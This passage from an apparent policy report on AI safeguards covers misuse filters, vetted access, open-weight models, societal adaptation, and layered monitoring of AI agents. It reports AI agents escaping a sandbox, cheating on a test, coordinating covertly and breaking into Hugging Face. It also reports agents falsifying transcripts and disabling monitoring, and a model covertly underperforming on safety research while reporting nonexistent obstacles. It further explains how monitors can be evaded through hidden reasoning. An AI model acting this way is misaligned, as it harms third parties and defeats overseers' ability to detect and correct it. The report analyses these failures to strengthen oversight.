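The 85% figure alone doesn't show whether the filter improved, because a developer can cut false alarms by making a filter more accurate or just by making it less strict. An outsider would also need to know the share of dangerous requests that got through before and after the change. Anthropic reports only that it verified that the new filter would still generally trigger on harmful content. The company evidently doesn't consider the problem solved. In November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*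 (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse.

### Restricted release to defenders

Cyber capability can be more useful to defenders than to attackers if they get it first. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company instead gave the model to selected organisations that build or run important software, through its Project Glasswing programme.

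The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve major technology companies among the first partners. The project had about 50 partners by late May, including Cloudflare, Cisco and at least one bank, and roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

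Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in them as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 91% were real, which is a good rate for an automatic search, and that 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

Repair went much more slowly. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 fixes for 1,596 reports across all severities, or 6%. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. These counts were early, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, but Anthropic described the backlog as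 a genuine problem.

Others trusted the figures less. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without showing the details. In September the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings and could not reconcile the entries with Anthropic's count of 421 fixes, though it still considered such tools very valuable for finding flaws. Maintainers had probably fixed many more flaws by September than by May, but the total is uncertain. Results like Mozilla's are better evidence, because the organisation that fixed the flaws can confirm them.

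Defenders had exclusive access to the capability for about two months, and in that time maintainers fixed only a small part of the flaws reported to them. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, and according to Goldman it was by then confident in its new safeguards. Work on those safeguards may have been nearly finished in May.

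Fable 5's cyber filter is meant to block requests to plan an attack, write code that exploits a flaw, or evade a victim's defences (The Hacker News, 2026). Security professionals do all three when a client pays them to test its defences. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program therefore exempts such users from some of the filters. OpenAI had announced similar plans in December 2025, with graded rights for defenders, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*.

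In Shovelain's terms, vetting can unlock a capacity for one group while it stays locked for everyone else. How well this works depends on how reliable the vetting is. A thief with a verified user's password gets the same exemptions as the user, and so does a dishonest employee. The company also chooses whom to vet, and a bank is easier to notice than a volunteer whose code runs in thousands of other programs.

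### Open-weight models

Filters, account checks and vetting stop working when someone other than the provider runs the model. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, concluded that capable models on local hardware make it impossible to detect misuse for weapons or enforce safeguards against it. The provider has no account to close, and investigators have no record of what the user asked.

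The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to act before publishing it. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the text used midway through training and from the practice tasks on which the model later learned by trial and error, but kept the general programming material.

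On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained with the material scored 90.5%, and a version trained without it scored 81.0%. Moonshot says the lower-scoring version still outperformed the company's previous model.

The removal lowered the model's score by about a tenth and doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model kept most of its hacking ability, probably because attackers need much the same skills as programmers, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out where it will break. Moonshot could probably lower the score further only by making the model worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for. Removal might work better for knowledge that few other tasks require, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, but it would also make the model less useful to scientists who study that pathogen.

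Restoring knowledge that a model lacks is harder than switching off a filter, although someone with the weights and suitable data could train the model further. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim is modest, because a developer can meet it and still publish a model that would have been at the frontier a year earlier.

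How long frontier developers' own controls stay useful depends on how far open models lag behind. Casper and Mindermann's estimate, mentioned earlier, was 3 to 12 months. Amodei wrote in a November essay that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The two estimates roughly agree, though they measure slightly different gaps because some Chinese developers keep their best weights private. With a lag of 3 to 12 months from April 2026, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between July 2026 and April 2027.

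### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why this gap keeps closing. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match it for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years. Toner notes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

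A policy can target the most capable models at any given time or a fixed level of capability. Limits on the largest computing clusters may work for the first, since few organisations can build such clusters. Misuse is a problem of the second kind, because a model that can help a novice make smallpox is just as dangerous when it is three years out of date. Toner compares the spread of such a capability to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. She concludes that trying to prevent that spread permanently would be both ineffective and invasive.

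Toner instead treats the lag as an "adaptation buffer". Once a frontier model has a dangerous capability, people know roughly what criminals will be able to do when it spreads, and they have until then to prepare. In her view, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, for example by keeping new models private for some months, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. Filters and vetted access are still worth having on this view, but mainly because they give people more time to prepare.

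### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how to use that time. It describes five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. The controls described so far act on the first two steps. Moonshot changed what it developed, while Anthropic's filters and vetting limit who gets which capabilities. Adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the other three, with measures the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy.

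In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and addresses private (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot rely on them (remedy). All these measures would work just as well against a criminal who wrote the emails himself.

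The next table applies the scheme to three larger threats. The measures against cyberattack and election manipulation are examples from Bernardi and colleagues, and those against an engineered pathogen are mostly Toner's.

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders | Criminal penalties; proof that an account belongs to a human |
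| Defence | Finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them | Disease monitoring; stocks of protective equipment | Labels that record where a video came from |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments | Independent investigation; in extreme cases, a new election |

Screening DNA orders is a good example of avoidance because it controls something an AI model cannot supply. A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and usually orders it from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want the DNA. If something looks wrong, it can ask questions or refuse the order. These checks work the same way whether the customer's instructions came from Fable 5,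 an open-weight model or a textbook. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the organisers supplied the materials, so the novices never faced this screening.

Judged by the requirements for a good regulator, screening does well on independence and timing, because the AI developer has no say in it and the check comes before anyone has made anything. It is weaker on coverage. It does nothing about chemical weapons or about someone who already has the pathogen, and a company that does not screen can undo much of the protection provided by those that do. Comparison with known threats is also less likely to catch a new design, which is the case Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds address. Toner would like governments to build on the rules for such screening in President Biden's executive order on AI.

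Repairing software faster is a form of defence, but repairs have to keep pace with attacks. The Hacker News reports Anthropic's finding that a model of the Mythos class can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours, or sometimes minutes, where this used to take weeks. Current practices assume it still takes weeks. By convention, researchers wait around 45 days after a fix is available before they publish the details of a flaw, so that users have time to install it. For a hospital that installs updates once a month, a risk that used to be moderate is now much larger.

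Better tools help only where somebody is ready to use them. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic says this number is much higher than the 75 open-source fixes because a company can change its own code directly, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. Paying maintainers may therefore do more good than finding more bugs for them. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It also recommends measures that do not depend on any one fix arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full records of network activity.

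Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep doing this. The cycle is most likely to stall when people have to carry out the response. They point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. If an adaptation buffer lasts a year, a response at that pace would come long after the capability had spread.

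### Where defence may be too weak

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They argue that a strategy based on defence has to succeed in every field where AI could help someone cause mass death, and they expect some weapons to be much easier to make than to stop. Biological weapons are their main example.

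Software can be repaired faster than people can be vaccinated. Once a programmer has fixed a flaw, copies of the fix cost almost nothing and can reach millions of machines in a day. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, some of whom will refuse it, and the disease spreads in the meantime. AI may greatly speed up vaccine design but speed up the later steps much less.

Toner partly accepts the argument that defenders will always have better models than attackers, so next year's model can protect against this year's, but she treats this as one part of using the buffer well. A better model in a laboratory does not protect a water company that has not installed any defences. She also admits that her approach could fail if several dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made existing public models much better at hacking.

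Barnett and Scher's argument is strong against relying on defence alone, which neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues propose, but much weaker against building defences at all. Barnett and Scher themselves suggest that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at little cost, and that strict control of the supply chains for dangerous technologies would make a defensive strategy more viable, though such control would need far more government involvement. The case for restricting a capability is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Delaying the spread of a hacking tool by a month gives defenders a month to make repairs, but in biology there may be nothing to repair, and the delay has to last until the vaccine factories and stockpiles exist.

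## Monitoring and stopping AI agents

A filter checks what a model writes to a user, but an agent can work for hours with nobody watching. A regulator for agents therefore has to detect a harmful action and stop the agent before it does much more. Stock markets have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers, because trading computers can lose money faster than people can read the figures.

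### Halts and limits on stock exchanges

US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and they close for the day if it reaches 20%. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Because the thresholds are set in advance, nobody has to decide whether a panic is under way. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

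A market-wide halt does little about a single firm's faulty computer. US rules therefore also require brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The broker's system must reject an order that would take the firm or its customer over a preset financial limit, or that looks like a mistake in price or size.

The trading firm Knight Capital relied on people to enforce such limits, and on 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million. It had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where an old function became active again. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, that server sent out millions of orders in about 45 minutes.

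The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises US markets, published the findings of its investigation in 2013. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before trading opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders, so it worked only if someone watching a screen stepped in. The unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have cut the server off almost at once. When staff intervened, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

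### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off many of the usual safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

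The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task and instead looked for solutions elsewhere. Much of this effort was pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

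They were supposed to work separately, but they left each other notes on an internal service, which became an improvised message board. There they shared discoveries and divided up the work. The main events, mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, were as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
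| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and the message board, and decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which clears the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | The agents regain internet access and rebuild the board |
| 11–13 July | The agents run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories |
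| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to stop the tests, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time OpenAI told it what had happened. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

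Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* stresses the alerts that OpenAI did not act on. The sensing part of the control loop worked in May and again in June, when staff even found the right cause, but they decided to let the test continue. The leaders responsible for handling the July crash did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, so OpenAI restarted the tests without solving the underlying problem.

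Even the alert that worked took more than five hours to have any effect. It came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. With a few more hours, they might have been able to interfere with the monitoring.

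Hugging Face was faster partly because it used AI for defence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI system that sorts through security signals and that first flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the attack records in them looked like an attack. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run themselves. The filters were meant to prevent misuse but had hindered the defenders, and OpenAI afterwards gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted model for defensive work.

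### OpenAI's monitors and the duty to pause

OpenAI already had monitors that could have flagged the agents' behaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. In August, OpenAI announced a new setup that covers all trial-and-error training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

In the first stage, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions and reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

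OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff could let the test run because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

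The limits allow about an hour between detection and a pause. If the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log were spread evenly over a weekend, about 350 would occur in that hour. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents had internet access for days before they got into Hugging Face's servers, but far too slow for anything that moved as fast as Knight's server. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

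OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. Anthropic's newest misuse filter needs much less, but it only has to check an exchange of text, whereas the investigators may have to reconstruct hours of work. A company under commercial pressure could save a lot of computing by monitoring less.

OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It now runs untrusted code in stricter sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and has put independent network barriers around the riskiest work, so that an agent that defeats one still can't reach the internet. It also removed the service that had become the message board from that research environment. Like a broker's check on an order, these barriers act before the harm, and they don't require anyone to detect it or understand what the agent is trying to do. But they have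 to be free of flaws that the agent can find, and testing doesn't guarantee that, since OpenAI had tested the July sandbox too. Monitoring is therefore still necessary to catch whatever gets through.

### What changed by November

At the end of October, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company described the system as four layers. The technology site Diario TI summarised them in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*:

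- Layer 0 is the set of detectors on internal activity, which OpenAI has tuned to miss as little as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent work with the same context the agent had.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's full history and run code to check what happened.
- Layer 3 compares the agent's record with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person. It covers only sensitive work.

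Giving layer 1 access to the agent's context makes sense because the AI judges in the experiments did much better when they could read the material behind an answer. Layer 3 adds material that the agent did not write. In layer 2, OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The security investigator looks for incidents that need a response now, such as an escape from a sandbox, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.

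The most important training runs and the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip layer 0 and go directly to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so success was to be expected. A real case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that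 the system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI, which had needed days to react in July, then paused its most advanced training runs while it improved the isolation.

The coverage still has gaps. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) found that outside the most advanced training, OpenAI's alerts reached people only during office hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic were switched off. If an agent misbehaved on a Friday night, staff might not be alerted until Monday. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a weekend. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of the system in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have escaped review. OpenAI has since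 fixed most of the faults they found.

Anthropic relies more on checking afterwards. An automated system reviews the records of internal use, but for part of the traffic it reads only a random 0.2%. That part included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into other people's systems. If only a handful of sessions were bad, even a perfect reviewer would probably read none of them. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. That is an uncomfortable basis for confidence because those abilities keep growing.

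### Why most alarms are false

Like misuse filters, even good monitors of agents produce mostly false alarms, because the behaviour they look for is rare. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a company runs a million agent sessions and that 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, and the chance that any given alarm is real is

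9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

At half an hour per alarm, finding nine real cases would take about 500 hours. With a duty to pause, every alarm that reviewers can't clear in time also stops somebody's work. People who have dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row are likely to dismiss the next one too, so a company with a monitor like this could overlook real warnings, much as Knight did with its 97 emails.

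A second stage can then examine only the flagged sessions and spend more time on each. If it recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, it passes on about 8 harmful sessions and 10 harmless ones. Nearly half of the alarms that reach a person are then real, and reviewing them takes 9 hours instead of 500.

The second stage also misses some harmful sessions. The first stage missed one harmful session in ten, and the two stages together missed about two in ten. Later stages cannot recover what the first stage missed, so it makes sense to tune the first stage to flag too much and let later stages clear the false alarms.

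The improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both tend to misclassify the same harmless sessions, the second stage might wrongly confirm 30% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%. A person would then get about 300 false alarms, and fewer than 3% of the alarms reaching them would be real. Two monitors built from the same model are more likely to have this problem than a model paired with a network log.

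OpenAI also sends its reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its layer 0 detectors did not flag. In the example, this would add about 50,000 sessions to the second stage's work:

| Stage | Sessions examined | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second stage, flagged sessions only | 1,009 | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
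| Second stage, with the 5% sample | about 51,000 | 8.1 | about 510 | 1.6% |
| Third stage, as accurate as the second | about 518 | 7.3 | 5 | 59% |

The sample is useful because, over months, it lets the company learn what kinds of behaviour the first stage misses. It is unlikely to catch the one harmful session that the first stage missed, since it has only a 5% chance of including it, and it creates about 500 extra false alarms for a third stage to clear. OpenAI takes the sample because it is still finding out whether its detectors can detect forms of misalignment that nobody has seen before.

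### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read what an agent does, what it writes while reasoning, and the internal activity of the model that runs it.

Actions are the best evidence of what happened, because an agent can't break into a server without sending something to it. But actions often don't reveal the agent's purpose, since a security tester and an attacker may type the same command. The record of actions also has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's estimate that agents in the July incident successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The agents believed that a grader would read the transcripts. OpenAI found no attempt that had altered the logs its monitors receive. Both may be right if they examined different records. In later cases, agents went further and weakened internal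 safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of the agents then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Some harm involves no suspicious action. When OpenAI researchers gave Astra safety research to do, they noticed that it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the "safety" tasks and about 16% on the others. In most of the earlier sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors flagged nothing. Marcus Williams, who helped investigate, saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested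 that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. The researchers found the problem by noticing poor work and then running a comparison, and a monitor that looks for forbidden acts cannot replace those steps.

Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is the text a model produces for itself while it works on a problem. It can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In July, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others discussed their cheating just as openly, so OpenAI thinks its monitors would have caught these agents.

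A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only as long as nothing teaches the model to leave things out of it. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model may stop taking shortcuts, or it may only stop mentioning them, and it avoids the penalty either way. In the second case, anyone who relied on its reasoning would conclude that the model was behaving better, when it had only become harder to monitor.

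A developer who finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning will want to train them away, but training against the reasoning makes it a less reliable sign of what the model intends. Anthropic has a monitor that looks for cheating in training data and, as Diario TI reports, says it does not train its models against that monitor. This restraint is sensible, but outsiders would find it hard to verify.

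Reasoning may become less informative even without such penalties. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's warning that similar declines in future models would soon leave the company with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

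The remaining option is to monitor the model's internal activity. Detectors that do this, such as the probes in Anthropic's misuse filter, take little compute and don't depend on the model describing itself honestly. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that these probes and similar ones at Google DeepMind address misuse by people, and that neither company had addressed the possibility that training might teach a model to evade them. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, has since applied the method to misbehaviour by the model itself. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating on a task, and that probes can detect this signal while the agent is working.

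Henry points out that nobody seems to have used such methods on the July incident. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but could not query the main model. Henry argues that a model that behaves well only when watched can defeat a test, but may not be able to hide its computations as easily. That is plausible, but the methods are at an early stage. A probe detects what its developers trained it to detect, so it may miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

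In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", as quoted by Henry, including the behaviour of agents that reason at length in complex environments. OpenAI already uses detectors on internal activity, but only as the first of several stages, to select what the later stages examine.

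A model's reasoning, actions and internal activity are each insufficient evidence alone, but they fail in different ways. A model that leaves a plan out of its reasoning still has to act to carry it out, and a harmless-looking action may come with unusual internal activity. Comparing the three is therefore more useful than slightly improving any one of them.

### When AI oversees AI

People cannot read millions of agent sessions, so AI does most of this monitoring. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The paper calls for independent evaluators inside the companies to check, among other things, whether the monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect an agent that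 had gone rogue, and whether there are grounds to trust them.

A developer has to choose between two imperfect kinds of monitor. A monitor built from the newest model can follow what the agent is doing, but it may share the agent's faults, including whatever made the agent misbehave. An older, weaker model is easier to trust, because people have had more time to study it and it is less capable of deceiving them, but it may miss some of what the agent does. Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they watch, and very basic manipulation fooled the ones a METR researcher tested in March.

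Misbehaviour can also spread from one AI system to another, as it did among the agents in July. One agent stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to join in, but their refusals did not stop the others. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

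The July incident gives developers a reason to keep monitors out of the agents' shared channels, and to let monitors read what agents write without taking instructions from it. It doesn't show that an AI monitor would start to cheat after reading about cheating, because the agents involved were working side by side. Once agents have shared a trick, staff responding to an alarm need to stop the agent that set it off, find out which others saw the trick, and stop or restart those as well.

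Spreading misbehaviour also means that sessions can't be treated separately, as they were in the base-rate example. If ten harmful sessions all copy one trick, a monitor may catch all ten or miss all ten, depending on whether it recognises the trick. A 90% catch rate could then mean a 90% chance of catching all ten and a 10% chance of catching none. The average is the same, but missing all ten is much worse than missing one, particularly if the agents are pooling what they learn.

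For this reason, some of the controls should not depend on AI judgement. A stock exchange can halt trading when the market falls 7% without understanding the crash. An AI company could cut off any supposedly isolated environment as soon as it contacts the internet, before anyone works out why. Some alarms would be false, for example when an engineer had configured something wrongly, but such a contact is a fault whatever the cause, and a short interruption to a test does little harm. A rule like this could have triggered a cutoff in May, when agents first reached the internet without permission.

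Fixed limits of this kind suit harms that involve something countable, such as connections, spending, or the number of copies running. They can't detect an agent that does poor safety research or writes a subtle flaw into a program, because an agent can do either without exceeding a limit. For those harms, developers still depend on monitors they can only partly trust, and on limiting how much important work they give to agents.

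## Slowing development when safeguards lag

Filters, monitors and vaccine stockpiles all take time to build. People usually judge how much time they have from how fast AI has been improving, but automated AI research could make that judgement badly wrong. Getting better at chemistry makes a model more dangerous in that field, while a model that gets better at AI research can help produce successors sooner and make them more dangerous in every field.

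In the earlier example of cyber tests, the developer needed safeguards once its models could complete 10-hour tasks. If automated research doubles the pace of progress, task length doubles every two months instead of every four and grows 16-fold during the eight-month evaluation. The developer then needs safeguards once its models can complete 2.5-hour tasks.

If the other safety regulators cannot be ready in time, developers can slow down until they are. Deliberate delay is also a safety regulator, so it needs a sensor, a decision and an intervention.

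### When research counts as automated

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could do all the work of a large team of first-rate researchers, or greatly speed it up, in fields where rapid progress could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it tests only AI research ability, which is easier to assess.

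The company considers the threshold met if its models pass either of two tests:

- Replacement: the models could take over from all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

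"Twice the rate" means two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so the developer would need an 81-fold increase in one year to reach twice the rate.

Making every researcher twice as productive would probably not be enough to double the pace of AI progress. Suppose, generously, that they found better methods twice as fast, so that efficiency improved 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. Growth in chips would still be 3-fold, so the total would be 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81, or two years of normal progress, they would need a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which normally takes three years. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas,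 and twice as many ideas would compete for the same chips.

In July, Anthropic revised this threshold to exclude cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Progress in such cases might be much faster than it would be without AI, but still steady or even slowing. The exclusion seems right for deadlines, since the other regulators have to keep up with the actual pace. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

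OpenAI's lower level, High, applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The upper level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. At that pace, the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generation, would take four weeks.

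Five times the normal pace is far beyond Anthropic's doubling. At that pace, the developer in Anthropic's example would increase its effective computing by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, in a year. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the Critical level would come too late. If "several months" means six, models would make two and a half years of normal progress before OpenAI had to act (the post rounds this to three). The other indicator, a model that outperforms the best human researchers, also comes late, because such a model already has the dangerous capability.

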